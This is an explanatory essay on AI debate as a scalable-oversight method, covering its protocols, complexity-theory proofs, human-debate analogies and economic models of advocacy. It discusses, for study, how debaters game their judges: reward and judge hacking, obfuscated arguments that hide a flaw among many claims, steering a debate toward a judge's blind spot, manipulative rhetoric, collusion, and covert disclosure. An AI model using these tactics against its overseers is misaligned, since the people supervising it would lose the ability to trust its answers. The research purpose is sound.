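# Expert argument and truth: what disputation, debating and the courts show about AI debate as oversight

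## AI debate and the question of debater skill

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several methods of scalable oversight, the general name for ways people or weaker models can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check.

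### Why supervision gets hard

Developers steer language models largely by reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher ones. This works as long as the scorers can tell good outputs from bad, even if they could not do the task themselves. Irving and colleagues point out that someone who could not steer a robot through a backflip can still recognise one. But when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the scorer to find, RLHF will teach the model to sound truthful whether or not it is, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

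*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works on tasks that would take a person five to fifteen days and produces something like a research paper. The company wants to know that the agent has not sabotaged the work with false results, but a reviewer who has only an afternoon cannot redo two weeks of research.

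The problem remains when another AI model does the scoring. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a smaller model as its judge. After a while, the share of correct answers fell even as the reward kept rising. The model had learned to give answers the judge would accept even when they were wrong, a failure researchers call judge hacking.

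### How a debate produces a reward

In the original protocol, both debaters see a question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Kenton and colleagues use a close variant in which one player writes a solution and the other criticises it. They poll the judge model eight times. If the solver gets a fraction r of the votes, its reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r, so a solver with six of the eight votes gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The training algorithm then makes the behaviour that got more reward more likely. The two players can be copies of one model, as in the self-play that produced superhuman Go programs. After training, the system can answer questions without debating.

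A transcript covers very little of what the debaters could have argued. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. Nobody has mentioned beaches or prices. If Alice is a strong player, she would have used a better objection if she had one, so the failure of her passport objection is evidence that the others fail too. In idealised models, this lets a judge settle questions far harder than any it could check alone. The inference is weaker when the players are less skilled. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent brought up the relevant criticisms.

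### One debate, and one adviser alone

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. This information asymmetry stood in for the debaters having greater knowledge. Each debater had three turns of at most 150 words, and a tool marked which quotations matched the story exactly.

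One question was who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. Both answers described her as Eddie's friend and neighbour, who goes on a hike with him. Debater A said, correctly, that they prospected for uranium, found nothing and ate lunch. Debater B said Eddie spent the hike teaching her about isotopes. In the opening round, A quoted lines about searching all morning and eating sandwiches, while B quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. A judge who stopped there would have seen two plausible cases, each supported by quotations.

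A then pointed out that Eddie gives this explanation later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. B offered another of Eddie's explanations and called the hike an educational journey. When A pressed the timeline again, B fell back on the claim that Teena learns throughout the story and that the timing didn't matter. The human judge was 85% confident in A's answer. Khan and colleagues did not train on such verdicts, but a developer who rewarded each side with the judge's confidence in its answer would give A 0.85 and B 0.15. Over many debates, this would make quoting passages out of context a losing strategy.

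Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In one session that Khan and colleagues print, the consultant had to defend the false claim that a senator had chewed out a character named Conners. When the judge asked for evidence of a senator, the consultant offered a line about a senator's secretary. When the judge asked for evidence of the confrontation itself, the consultant said the context implied it, and the judge rejected the answer.

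So a judge can catch a lone liar. This one noticed that a word in the claim had no support, which a judge could see without reading the story. Teena's judge would have had a harder time, because nothing in a speech about isotopes shows that it took place at dinner, and someone who had read the story had to point that out. In another session, a judge put 95% confidence in a truthful consultant, citing the many direct quotations, which could have helped a dishonest consultant nearly as much.

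However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak. Their adviser argues for whatever answer it produced. Assigned sides also depart from the original idea of debate, where both players choose their answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters assign a debater to lie because they want to see whether lying can win.

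### The assumption about very good debaters

In *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a forum post summarising a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, Eli Tyre wrote that AI debate relies on the assumption that, as skill at arguing grows without limit, "the optimal debate strategy converges to making valid arguments for true conclusions". If so, Tyre wrote, a sufficiently powerful debate system is a safe source of answers, other problems aside, but if not, debate adds no guarantee of safety.

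The reason to believe it is the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to stay consistent with everything the judge might check, and the opponent chooses what to challenge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate this with a game in which two people argue about a photograph that the judge cannot see. The picture shows a puppy. The liar says it is a cat and marks a bit of floppy ear that looks pointed. The honest player answers that the cat's head would then have to be in a spot where there is only brick. The liar says the ear pokes out from behind the bricks. The honest player replies that there would then be an edge, but the marked patch is all one colour. The liar resigns. Each lie required another about a smaller part of the picture, until revealing a single pixel could have settled the dispute.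 Honest players usually won in informal play, but Irving and Askell are wary of the result because a judge can demand as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, and a machine might avoid the mistakes a human liar would make under that pressure.

The reason for doubt is that enough skill may make either side look right. One of Tyre's two analogies is public discourse, where simple and attractive falsehoods often beat complicated truths. In Tyre's example, the case for a minimum wage takes a few sentences, but the reply might take a short economics textbook, with something on every page for an opponent to attack. A commenter replied that judges should discount long arguments because they are less likely to be sound. That is fair, but it doesn't help when the truth needs a long argument. The minimum wage is also a weak example, because an example of falsehood winning needs a claim that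 is clearly false, and Tyre concedes in a footnote that better arguments for a minimum wage may exist.

The other analogy, to an efficient market, is more useful. Competition pushes prices towards the cost of production because rivals undercut any seller who charges more. Similarly, an opponent will take advantage if a debater leaves a better argument unused, and more capable debaters come closer to ideal play. But suppose that buyers reliably expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they get. The price still settles at cost, but the market produces more lollipops than buyers would want if they knew how much they would enjoy them. Debate is likewise efficient at producing arguments that win verdicts, so wherever a judge finds a false line of argument more convincing than the correct reply, strong debaters will find and use it.

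Tyre concludes that the assumption holds robustly only if no such cases exist, and doubts that this is true of human judges. That seems too strict as a practical test. Buhl and colleagues require only that the system err in at most a small fraction of cases, in a setting where a few errors do little damage. But the fraction has to stay small even when debaters are looking for the judge's weak spots, and a judge's ordinary error rate is little evidence that it will. Another commenter on Tyre's post expected that on complex questions, such as whether running some piece of software would be unsafe, a sufficiently skilled debater would find the claim and its denial about equally easy to argue. Irving and Askell suggest, only as an intuition, that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses, so that it helps judges above some threshold of ability and makes weak ones worse.

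Manipulative writing can sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add padding, needless jargon, logical fallacies or a framing meant to anchor the reader. Judgments moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, and the rewriting helped guilty and innocent suspects alike. The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure measures the effect of hand-picked tricks. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the tricks. That matters because the standard answer to concerns about manipulation, given by Julian Michael in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, is that the other debater will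 expose it and the judge can insist on good faith.

### Skill, skill gap and capability gap

"Better debaters" can mean several things, and the evidence is easy to misread without separating them.

Debater skill is how often a debater wins against other debaters. Khan and colleagues express it as an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, and computing this rating doesn't require knowing the right answers to the debated questions. A debater who leads by d points wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 100 points gives a win rate of about 64% and a lead of 400 gives about 91%.

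Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much more skilled than the other, it may be able to lie in ways the weaker one cannot refute. Self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself, mostly closes this skill gap, although speaking first or last may still favour one side.

Khan and colleagues measure the advantage of defending the truth by giving every debater two ratings, one for arguing correct answers and one for arguing incorrect ones. The difference is the truth advantage. When a debater faces a copy of itself, general skill cancels out and only this difference remains. If it is 100 points, the correct side wins about 64% of the time, whether both debaters are novices or experts. If the debater arguing the incorrect answer is 200 points more skilled, and the two effects simply add, the correct side's chance drops to about 36%. The result Liu and colleagues report is closer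 to a skill gap than to high skill on both sides, since only one debater had the tricks. If both had used them, the effects might have cancelled.

The capability gap lies between the debaters and the judge. It is both the reason for having a debate and the danger in it, since debaters who know no more than the judge have nothing useful to add. Researchers measure it in different ways:

- Hiding a text from the judge creates a gap in information.
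- Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, give their debaters no secret source. They use Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, and lay people or models with lower benchmark scores as judges.
- Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, place judges and debaters on one scale of general ability. On a test built around truthfulness, abler judges did better, while abler debaters were no better at getting a wrong verdict.
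- Elasky and colleagues compare how well critic and judge can each tell a right answer from a wrong one. Debate helped only where the critic was better at this and the judge checked its claims instead of merely summarising them. They had five pairings of models, so this is a hypothesis more than a law.

In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving asked along what dimension the debaters know more.

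Replacing both debaters with a newer model while keeping the same judge increases both the debaters' skill and the capability gap between debaters and judge, so either could explain a change in accuracy. Khan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by drawing up to sixteen arguments from the same model and keeping the most persuasive, which improves the debater's arguments without giving it new knowledge.

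When evenly matched debaters both improve and the judge stays the same, the judge's accuracy can rise, stay flat or fall. It rises if extra skill helps the honest side more, for instance because an honest debater stops overlooking good evidence. It stays flat if the gains cancel out, and further training then adds nothing. It falls if the extra skill mostly goes into misleading the judge. A fall would be the worst outcome for a developer, because tests on weaker debaters would make debate look more reliable than it is with stronger ones. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with skill in debate and fell in consultancy. Accuracy might also rise and then fall, if debaters learn to use evidence before they learn the judge's blind spots. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues without word limits, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem.

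### Why look at human argument

Irving and Askell proposed testing debate on people because the language models of 2019 could not argue well enough. Models now can, but another of their concerns still applies. If debaters are picked at random, honesty might win only because none of them has practised lying. Lawyers, scholastic disputants and tournament debaters have practised for years against opponents who did the same, before judges who often knew less than they did. Michael and colleagues recruited for this kind of experience, hiring twelve members of New York University's debate team and a student with six years of training in Jewish legal reasoning. Irving and colleagues also thought that knowing when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing AI debates.

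The comparison between human and AI debaters has limits. People argue for fees, standing or a cause, and an advocate caught lying may suffer for it in later cases, whereas an AI debater tries to win the current debate. Human disputes often have no agreed right answer, so we can learn from their history that experts argued well for both sides, but not how often the wrong side won. The rules also differ. A competitive debater loses credit for leaving an argument unanswered, while an AI debater should need to refute only one of the opponent's points, provided that the judge is not swayed by the others.

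The largest difference between human advocates and AI debaters is probably how much they practice. An advocate learns from the verdicts of many judges over one career, while an AI debater can train on millions of verdicts from the same judge and learn to exploit a quirk too slight for any advocate to notice. Human experience is therefore more likely to understate judge hacking than to exaggerate it.

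## Proofs that honest debaters can win, and what they assume

Researchers have proved that in some idealised debates a liar cannot win, however skilled. The proofs model the judge as a simple computer program and the debaters as far more powerful ones. The results depend heavily on how much more powerful the debaters are.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Complexity theory sorts questions by how much computing they take. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues use such a program, H, to represent a judge with limited time. Alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If an adviser supplies a solution for it to check, it can answer those in NP, such as whether a huge sudoku has a solution. If the adviser, Alice, also faces an opponent, Bob, the judge can find out whether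 she has a statement x on a question q such that H(q, x, y) favours her whatever statement y Bob replies with. Each extra exchange adds another layer of "there is a statement such that, for every reply".

If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these layers cover PSPACE, the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play leads to the right answer. The proof takes two lines because a textbook result already expresses every such problem as alternating moves and replies, which amount to a debate in which whoever defends the truth always has a winning move.

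The main example is counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The rules make her split her count between the two halves of the range, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat the process with that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
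| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime and finds that it is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her halves have to add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one half must be false too. If she had said six, Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

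Sixteen numbers take four splits and a million take about twenty. A thousand splits are enough for all the numbers with up to a thousand binary digits, which far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The judge only has to do some additions and test one number. The same halving can check a long simulation, with Alice stating the result at the midpoint and Bob choosing a half. This method fails if the simulation involves chance, because Alice can then pick random events that are each plausible but together produce an absurd outcome.

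Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that always lets the judge decide correctly. For a calculation that a circuit of s logic gates can perform, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits, which are the gate's output and its two inputs. For a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

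Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough for a question a million bits long, regardless of how hard it is to compute. That is slightly optimistic, because the circuit may have to be much larger than the question. If its size is the cube of the question's length, the formula gives about 63 queries, which is still very few. But counting bits is a poor way to measure a person's effort, and when a judge checks fewer places, the result depends more on getting each one right.

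### Flaws that nobody can locate

This all depends on Bob being able to point out the error. In the thousand-digit case, he would have to know how many primes lie in ranges that no computer could search. The theorems allow for this because they put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

Real debaters have limits, which a team at OpenAI encountered in debates between people. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which two people who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who did not. One debater argued honestly and the other argued for a wrong answer. One puzzle asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

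Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when very smart judges spent about an hour on them. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density, and the other debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. So the team made debaters break their arguments into short claims and pursue one at a time. Dishonest debaters then used ambiguous wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. In response, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment it made a statement. When the debaters were people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

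Cross-examination helped, but it didn't solve the problem that Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate with reasonable effort. They show how to make one in formal logic. Say Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that Bob can't settle, and she claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it can't imply a falsehood, and if A is false, her first claim fails. Bob knows this, but he can only guess which one to attack. Alice defends the claim he attacks by splitting it in the same way with a new statement B. Her full argument now has four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds, one claim in 1,024 is false, so Bob is certain that there is an error, but any claim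 he picks is almost certainly true.

The judge can't take Bob's word for it, because a dishonest Bob faced with a sound argument would also say that it must contain a mistake he can't find.

Factoring is a more familiar example. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice can still claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains none. Both players know she is wrong, but Bob would have to find a factor to identify the false range, and RSA encryption depends on this being impractical. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because Bob could explain why his test is easier to check than her ranges.

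The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest explanations were also long, reaching around 30 claims before half the argument had been laid out, and the largest disagreement at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96%. The expert's real reason for rejecting a line of argument might be an intuition built up over many problems, which a layperson can't check. This evidence comes from a small team's own debates. Barnes and Christiano don't report how often the tactic won, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the tactic's logic holds regardless of how often people managed to use it.

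Matching the debaters in skill doesn't remove the problem, and more skill on both sides may make it worse. Alice only has to write the branch that Bob attacks, so each extra level requires just one more plausible split from her but doubles the number of places where the error could be. As both debaters improve, she can add more levels, and Bob has to become exponentially better at searching to keep up. She will also get better at choosing claims that sound like an honest debater's. A more skilled Bob might discover a shortcut through the argument, but the rules don't guarantee that one exists. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters themselves run in polynomial time, the class of questions with trustworthy answers shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the questions with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full.

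### Letting the critic be unsure

One repair is to make Alice write out that full proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that does this, doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with realistic computing power can always win. But a programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a version of the proof that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

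Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob is the estimator and only gives probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely a "yes" is. Alice earns more the more probability he puts on her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together decide it.
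3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. These imply a new probability for the original claim. Alice gains if it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she predicted and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
5. At the bottom, the judge decides the remaining claim directly. Alice gains or loses according to the gap between the verdict and Bob's last figure.

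Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds carry more weight.

Suppose Alice truthfully defends a claim that holds if at least two of three subclaims do. All three are true, and the judge can check any of them. In this small case, the first payment has a weight of 4/9, the consistency check 2/3 and the judge's verdict 1. An honest Bob says 100% throughout, so Alice collects only the first payment, 0.44. A dishonest Bob starts at 20%. If he then rates each subclaim at 90% and treats them as independent, they imply about 97% for the main claim, and Alice, having said "too low", profits from the gap. To stay consistent, he has to rate each subclaim at about 29%. Alice picks one, the judge finds it true, and she gains 0.71. With a first payment of 0.09, her total is 0.80, so Bob would have done better to be honest.

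Suppose Alice lies by hiding one false subclaim among ten, and neither player can tell which it is. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his giving the main claim no chance of being true, since it requires all ten. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again one level down, he is off by about one point. She can't make much money from his errors because she doesn't know where they are. Bob therefore wins even though nobody can locate the flaw, whereas Alice would have won the older game.

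The drawback is that some sound arguments lose as well. A correct proof with a hundred necessary steps looks much like an obfuscated one, and Bob can defeat it by doubting every step slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For a hundred necessary steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step makes the conclusion certain to be wrong if exactly one step fails each time. By contrast, if two thirds of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most do has a ρ of 4, because a critic has to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, to overturn it.

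Alice loses if she knows only unstable arguments for a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then rejects a true claim instead of accepting a false one. They suggest that debaters might give machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for the rest. That seems reasonable for literature reviews. It is more awkward for a claim that software contains no sabotage, because a single bad line can make the claim false. Overlapping tests may make such a claim more stable.

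The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one. The computing power that Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so splits have to stay small. The way the original version of the main theorem defined stability caused an error, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed for a revision in July 2026.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, later gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's split is too fragile, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support some assumption, when at most half do. She must then have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so a single random pick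 from those has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, Bob objects that one mistake would overturn the result.

With d levels of splitting, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates would catch a lie 95% of the time. With 99 subclaims per split, checking every claim at the lowest level would take 970,299 checks. The guarantee now covers each individual question, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other does.

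Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such a problem if it treats the judge as a black box, which debaters can question but not look inside. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ judgments, which is a million for ρ = 100 and three levels. About 20 bits were enough in the work on query complexity only because Bob always knew where to point.

### A judge with a blind spot

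These results assume that the judge answers the last step correctly. Suppose the judge of the prime-counting game wrongly believes that 91 (7 × 13) is prime but is right about every other number below 128. Alice claims there are 32 primes in that range, when there are 31, and at each split she adds the extra prime to the count for the half that contains 91. Bob disputes the wrong count every time, the debate arrives at 91, and the judge rules for Alice. Alice can win this way every time, even though Bob makes no mistakes and the judge is right about more than 99% of the numbers. This is judge hacking, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a related failure in models trained against their own verdicts.

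If a judge's errors are random, they will average out when the judge is asked again or several judges are asked. Systematic errors won't, but a debate can still allow for them if they affect at most a fraction ε of questions. Before the debate, Bob commits to a rule that marks up to that fraction of questions, and he supplies the answer himself whenever the debate reaches a marked one. The rule would be too long to write down, so a saved copy of Bob can be used in its place, and random sampling can be used to check that the copy doesn't mark too many questions.

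In the prime game, Bob can now mark 91 and beat the lie. But he can also beat an honest Alice who claims there are exactly 31 primes, by marking 89 and saying it isn't prime. She could still win by claiming there are at least 30. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her claim holds even if any ε of the judge's answers are wrong. This condition is closely related to stability, and it too rules out arguments that need every step to be right.

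ε seems hard to measure because the questions that matter most have no known answers to check against. Researchers could give a sample of these questions to larger teams of experts with more time, which would catch errors caused by haste or ignorance but not mistakes that the experts share. Developers could also raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little, but that would base the value on what keeps debate useful rather than on what is safe.

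It also matters which questions are counted. The number 91 makes up less than 1% of the numbers in the example, but every one of Alice's dishonest debates ends on it, so ε can be tiny even though the judge gets all of those debates wrong. Counting over all possible questions can also hurt the honest side, because Bob could mark everything on a narrow topic and stay within his limit, leaving an honest Alice unable to prove anything about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that still need better protocols.

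### Debaters who are merely very good

In the halving game, if Bob even once disputes a half that is true, Alice can win by telling the truth from then on. If he chooses correctly 99% of the time at each split, he catches a lie in about 82% of debates with twenty splits. At 95% per split, this drops to 36%. With a thousand splits, he would catch only 37% of lies even if he chose correctly 99.9% of the time. The PSPACE theorem assumes that Bob never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal debaters would miss some arguments without trying to mislead anyone, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

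Li and colleagues' protocol is more forgiving, because Bob only has to sample at random and the debate can run many times. But Alice has to know the right answer to every subclaim she might face. Everyone also has to agree in advance on a rule for how the subclaims decide the main claim, and arguments in ordinary language rarely come with one.

The proofs also don't show that training will produce the debaters they describe. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him in the proof needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it and training has to find him some other way. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, so that when one starts lying again, it wins for a while. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times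 for each update to Alice, so that he is always adapted to her current behaviour.

The proofs also give developers something to measure, which is Alice's average payoff. If she can make stable arguments and knows the answers to her subclaims, honesty earns her at least a known amount on average, so a lower figure means that training has failed or one of these conditions doesn't hold. A high payoff is reassuring only if Bob is close to the best critic that training could produce and the judge is right about the claims at the bottom.

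## Models of advocates before an imperfect judge

Economists have also modelled debate, mostly to study courts, lobbying and regulation. In their models, each advocate wants a particular decision, and the judge may be naive or badly informed. This is more realistic than assuming that the judge is always right about the last step, but most of these models don't allow advocates to lie.

### When rivals bring out the facts

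Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assume that the parties can hide information but can't falsify it, so the judge can verify anything a party discloses.

A sophisticated judge may not need competing advocates, because she knows what each party wants and draws conclusions from what it leaves out. Suppose a seller knows a car's condition on a scale from 1 to 10 and has a certificate that proves it. A seller with a 10 will show the certificate. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 will show the certificate too, and so on down the scale until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing it.

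An unsophisticated judge learns only what somebody shows her. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, competition helps her if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. For example, two builders bidding for a bridge will point out the flaws in each other's designs, but neither will mention that the town doesn't need a bridge. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough for a judge who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. However, the judge needs less prior knowledge and less scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

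AI debate meets this condition when the debaters defend opposite answers and one answer is right, but not when both are wrong. Engels and colleagues also note that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, in which case their interests would no longer be opposed.

The assumption that claims can be verified is harder to meet. A debater can prove that a sentence appears in a story, but not that the context implies something. One remedy is to treat anything a debater hasn't proved as false, much as the car buyer does. Kenton and colleagues do this when a judge assesses a solution with no critic present. They tell the judge to mark the solution wrong if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, and warn that the solver may cite results that don't exist. A correct solution that cites a real theorem without proving it can therefore also be marked wrong.

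Some economists do allow for dishonesty. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* makes the cost of producing evidence depend on how a party has behaved. Evidence can then be useful even if a party could fake it, as long as faking it costs more than producing the real thing. A language model can write a false argument about as easily as a true one, so in AI debate the opponent's challenges have to make lying harder. Irving and colleagues assumed they would when they claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

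Even if debaters never lie, the judge may run out of time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debaters who take turns revealing single facts about the world, up to N facts each. The model excludes false statements on the grounds that an opponent would point them out and the judge could test and punish them. The judge updates correctly on each fact but doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal it. If the answer depends on at most N facts, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal them all.

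If the answer depends on more facts than the debaters can show, the judge can go badly wrong. Suppose 80 of a machine's 100 parts are sound, and the judge, who starts with no idea, must estimate that share. Each debater may show her ten parts. One shows ten sound parts, the other shows ten faulty ones, and she settles on 50%. She would have done the same for any true share from 10% to 90%. Kovařík and Carey reward debaters for being close to the judge's final belief, so a debater who answers "50%" beats one who answers "80%". The honest debater made no mistake and can't do better with more skill. Twenty parts picked at random would include sixteen sound ones on average and would have guided the judge much better.

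The choice among true statements matters even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that honest debaters still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In debates with cross-examination, they found that debaters could disclose a substantial amount about a hidden variable while still doing well enough at the task, so a developer who checked only the verdicts would not notice the disclosure.

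### Paying two partisans to investigate

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will find it. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain the argument in *Advocates* with a small model in which a decision maker can choose one policy, its opposite or the status quo. For example, she can raise a ministry's budget, cut it or leave it alone. There may be a good reason to raise it, a good reason to cut it, both or neither, and looking for either reason takes effort. She can see the evidence that turns up, but no outsider could verify it, so she can't write a contract that depends on it. She can only tie pay to the decision.

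Suppose each search costs 1 and finds evidence half the time. If a decision-maker hires one neutral investigator and pays him 4 when the budget changes, he has no reason to keep searching once he has found a reason to raise it. Looking for a reason to cut it would cost him another 1 and have an even chance of cancelling his evidence and losing him the 4. Paying him when the budget stays the same doesn't help much, because finding nothing leads to the same decision as finding two reasons that cancel out, so he could collect the money without looking.

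Now suppose she hires two advocates and pays each of them 4 only if the decision goes their way. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the other finds none, which happens a quarter of the time, so each advocate's expected pay is 1, just enough to cover the search. Both sides get investigated, and on average she pays only what the work costs.

This argument assumes that advocates can't forge evidence or, in this version, hide it, and that the decision maker weighs it correctly. It is a reason to expect more thorough investigation, but not a guarantee that a weak judge will understand what the investigators find.

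AI developers face a similar problem, because often the only thing they can reward is the judge's decision. A single adviser rewarded for persuading the judge has no incentive to look for the best objection to its own answer, while an opponent does. The comparison with wages isn't exact, since a developer can cheaply ask one model to argue both sides. But if training has rewarded the model only for persuading the judge, there is little reason to expect it to argue as well as it can for the side that would lose it the reward.

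Beniers and colleagues add that the order in which advocates search matters. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can at best achieve the status quo, which pays her nothing, so she may stop looking. They suggest letting one advocate search first and making the second's pay depend on the result. If the first has found a reason to raise the budget, the second earns 2 for finding evidence that keeps it where it is. The critic that Kenton and colleagues train is in much the same position, because it gains by lowering the judge's confidence in a solution and doesn't have to supply a better one. In the budget model, taking turns makes the decision slower or leaves less time for each search.

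In the models so far, advocates care only about the decision. People also dislike changing their minds, and *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, García and colleagues, 2025) models this. Two people hold views on three yes-or-no claims. They want true beliefs but dislike each change of mind. Each argument rules out some combinations of views, and anyone who holds one of these must move to the nearest remaining combination. If they care little about the truth, both refuse to debate, and on average half their beliefs are true. Caring more usually makes them more accurate, but in one range it makes them less accurate, because each more often picks arguments that keep the other from finding the truth.

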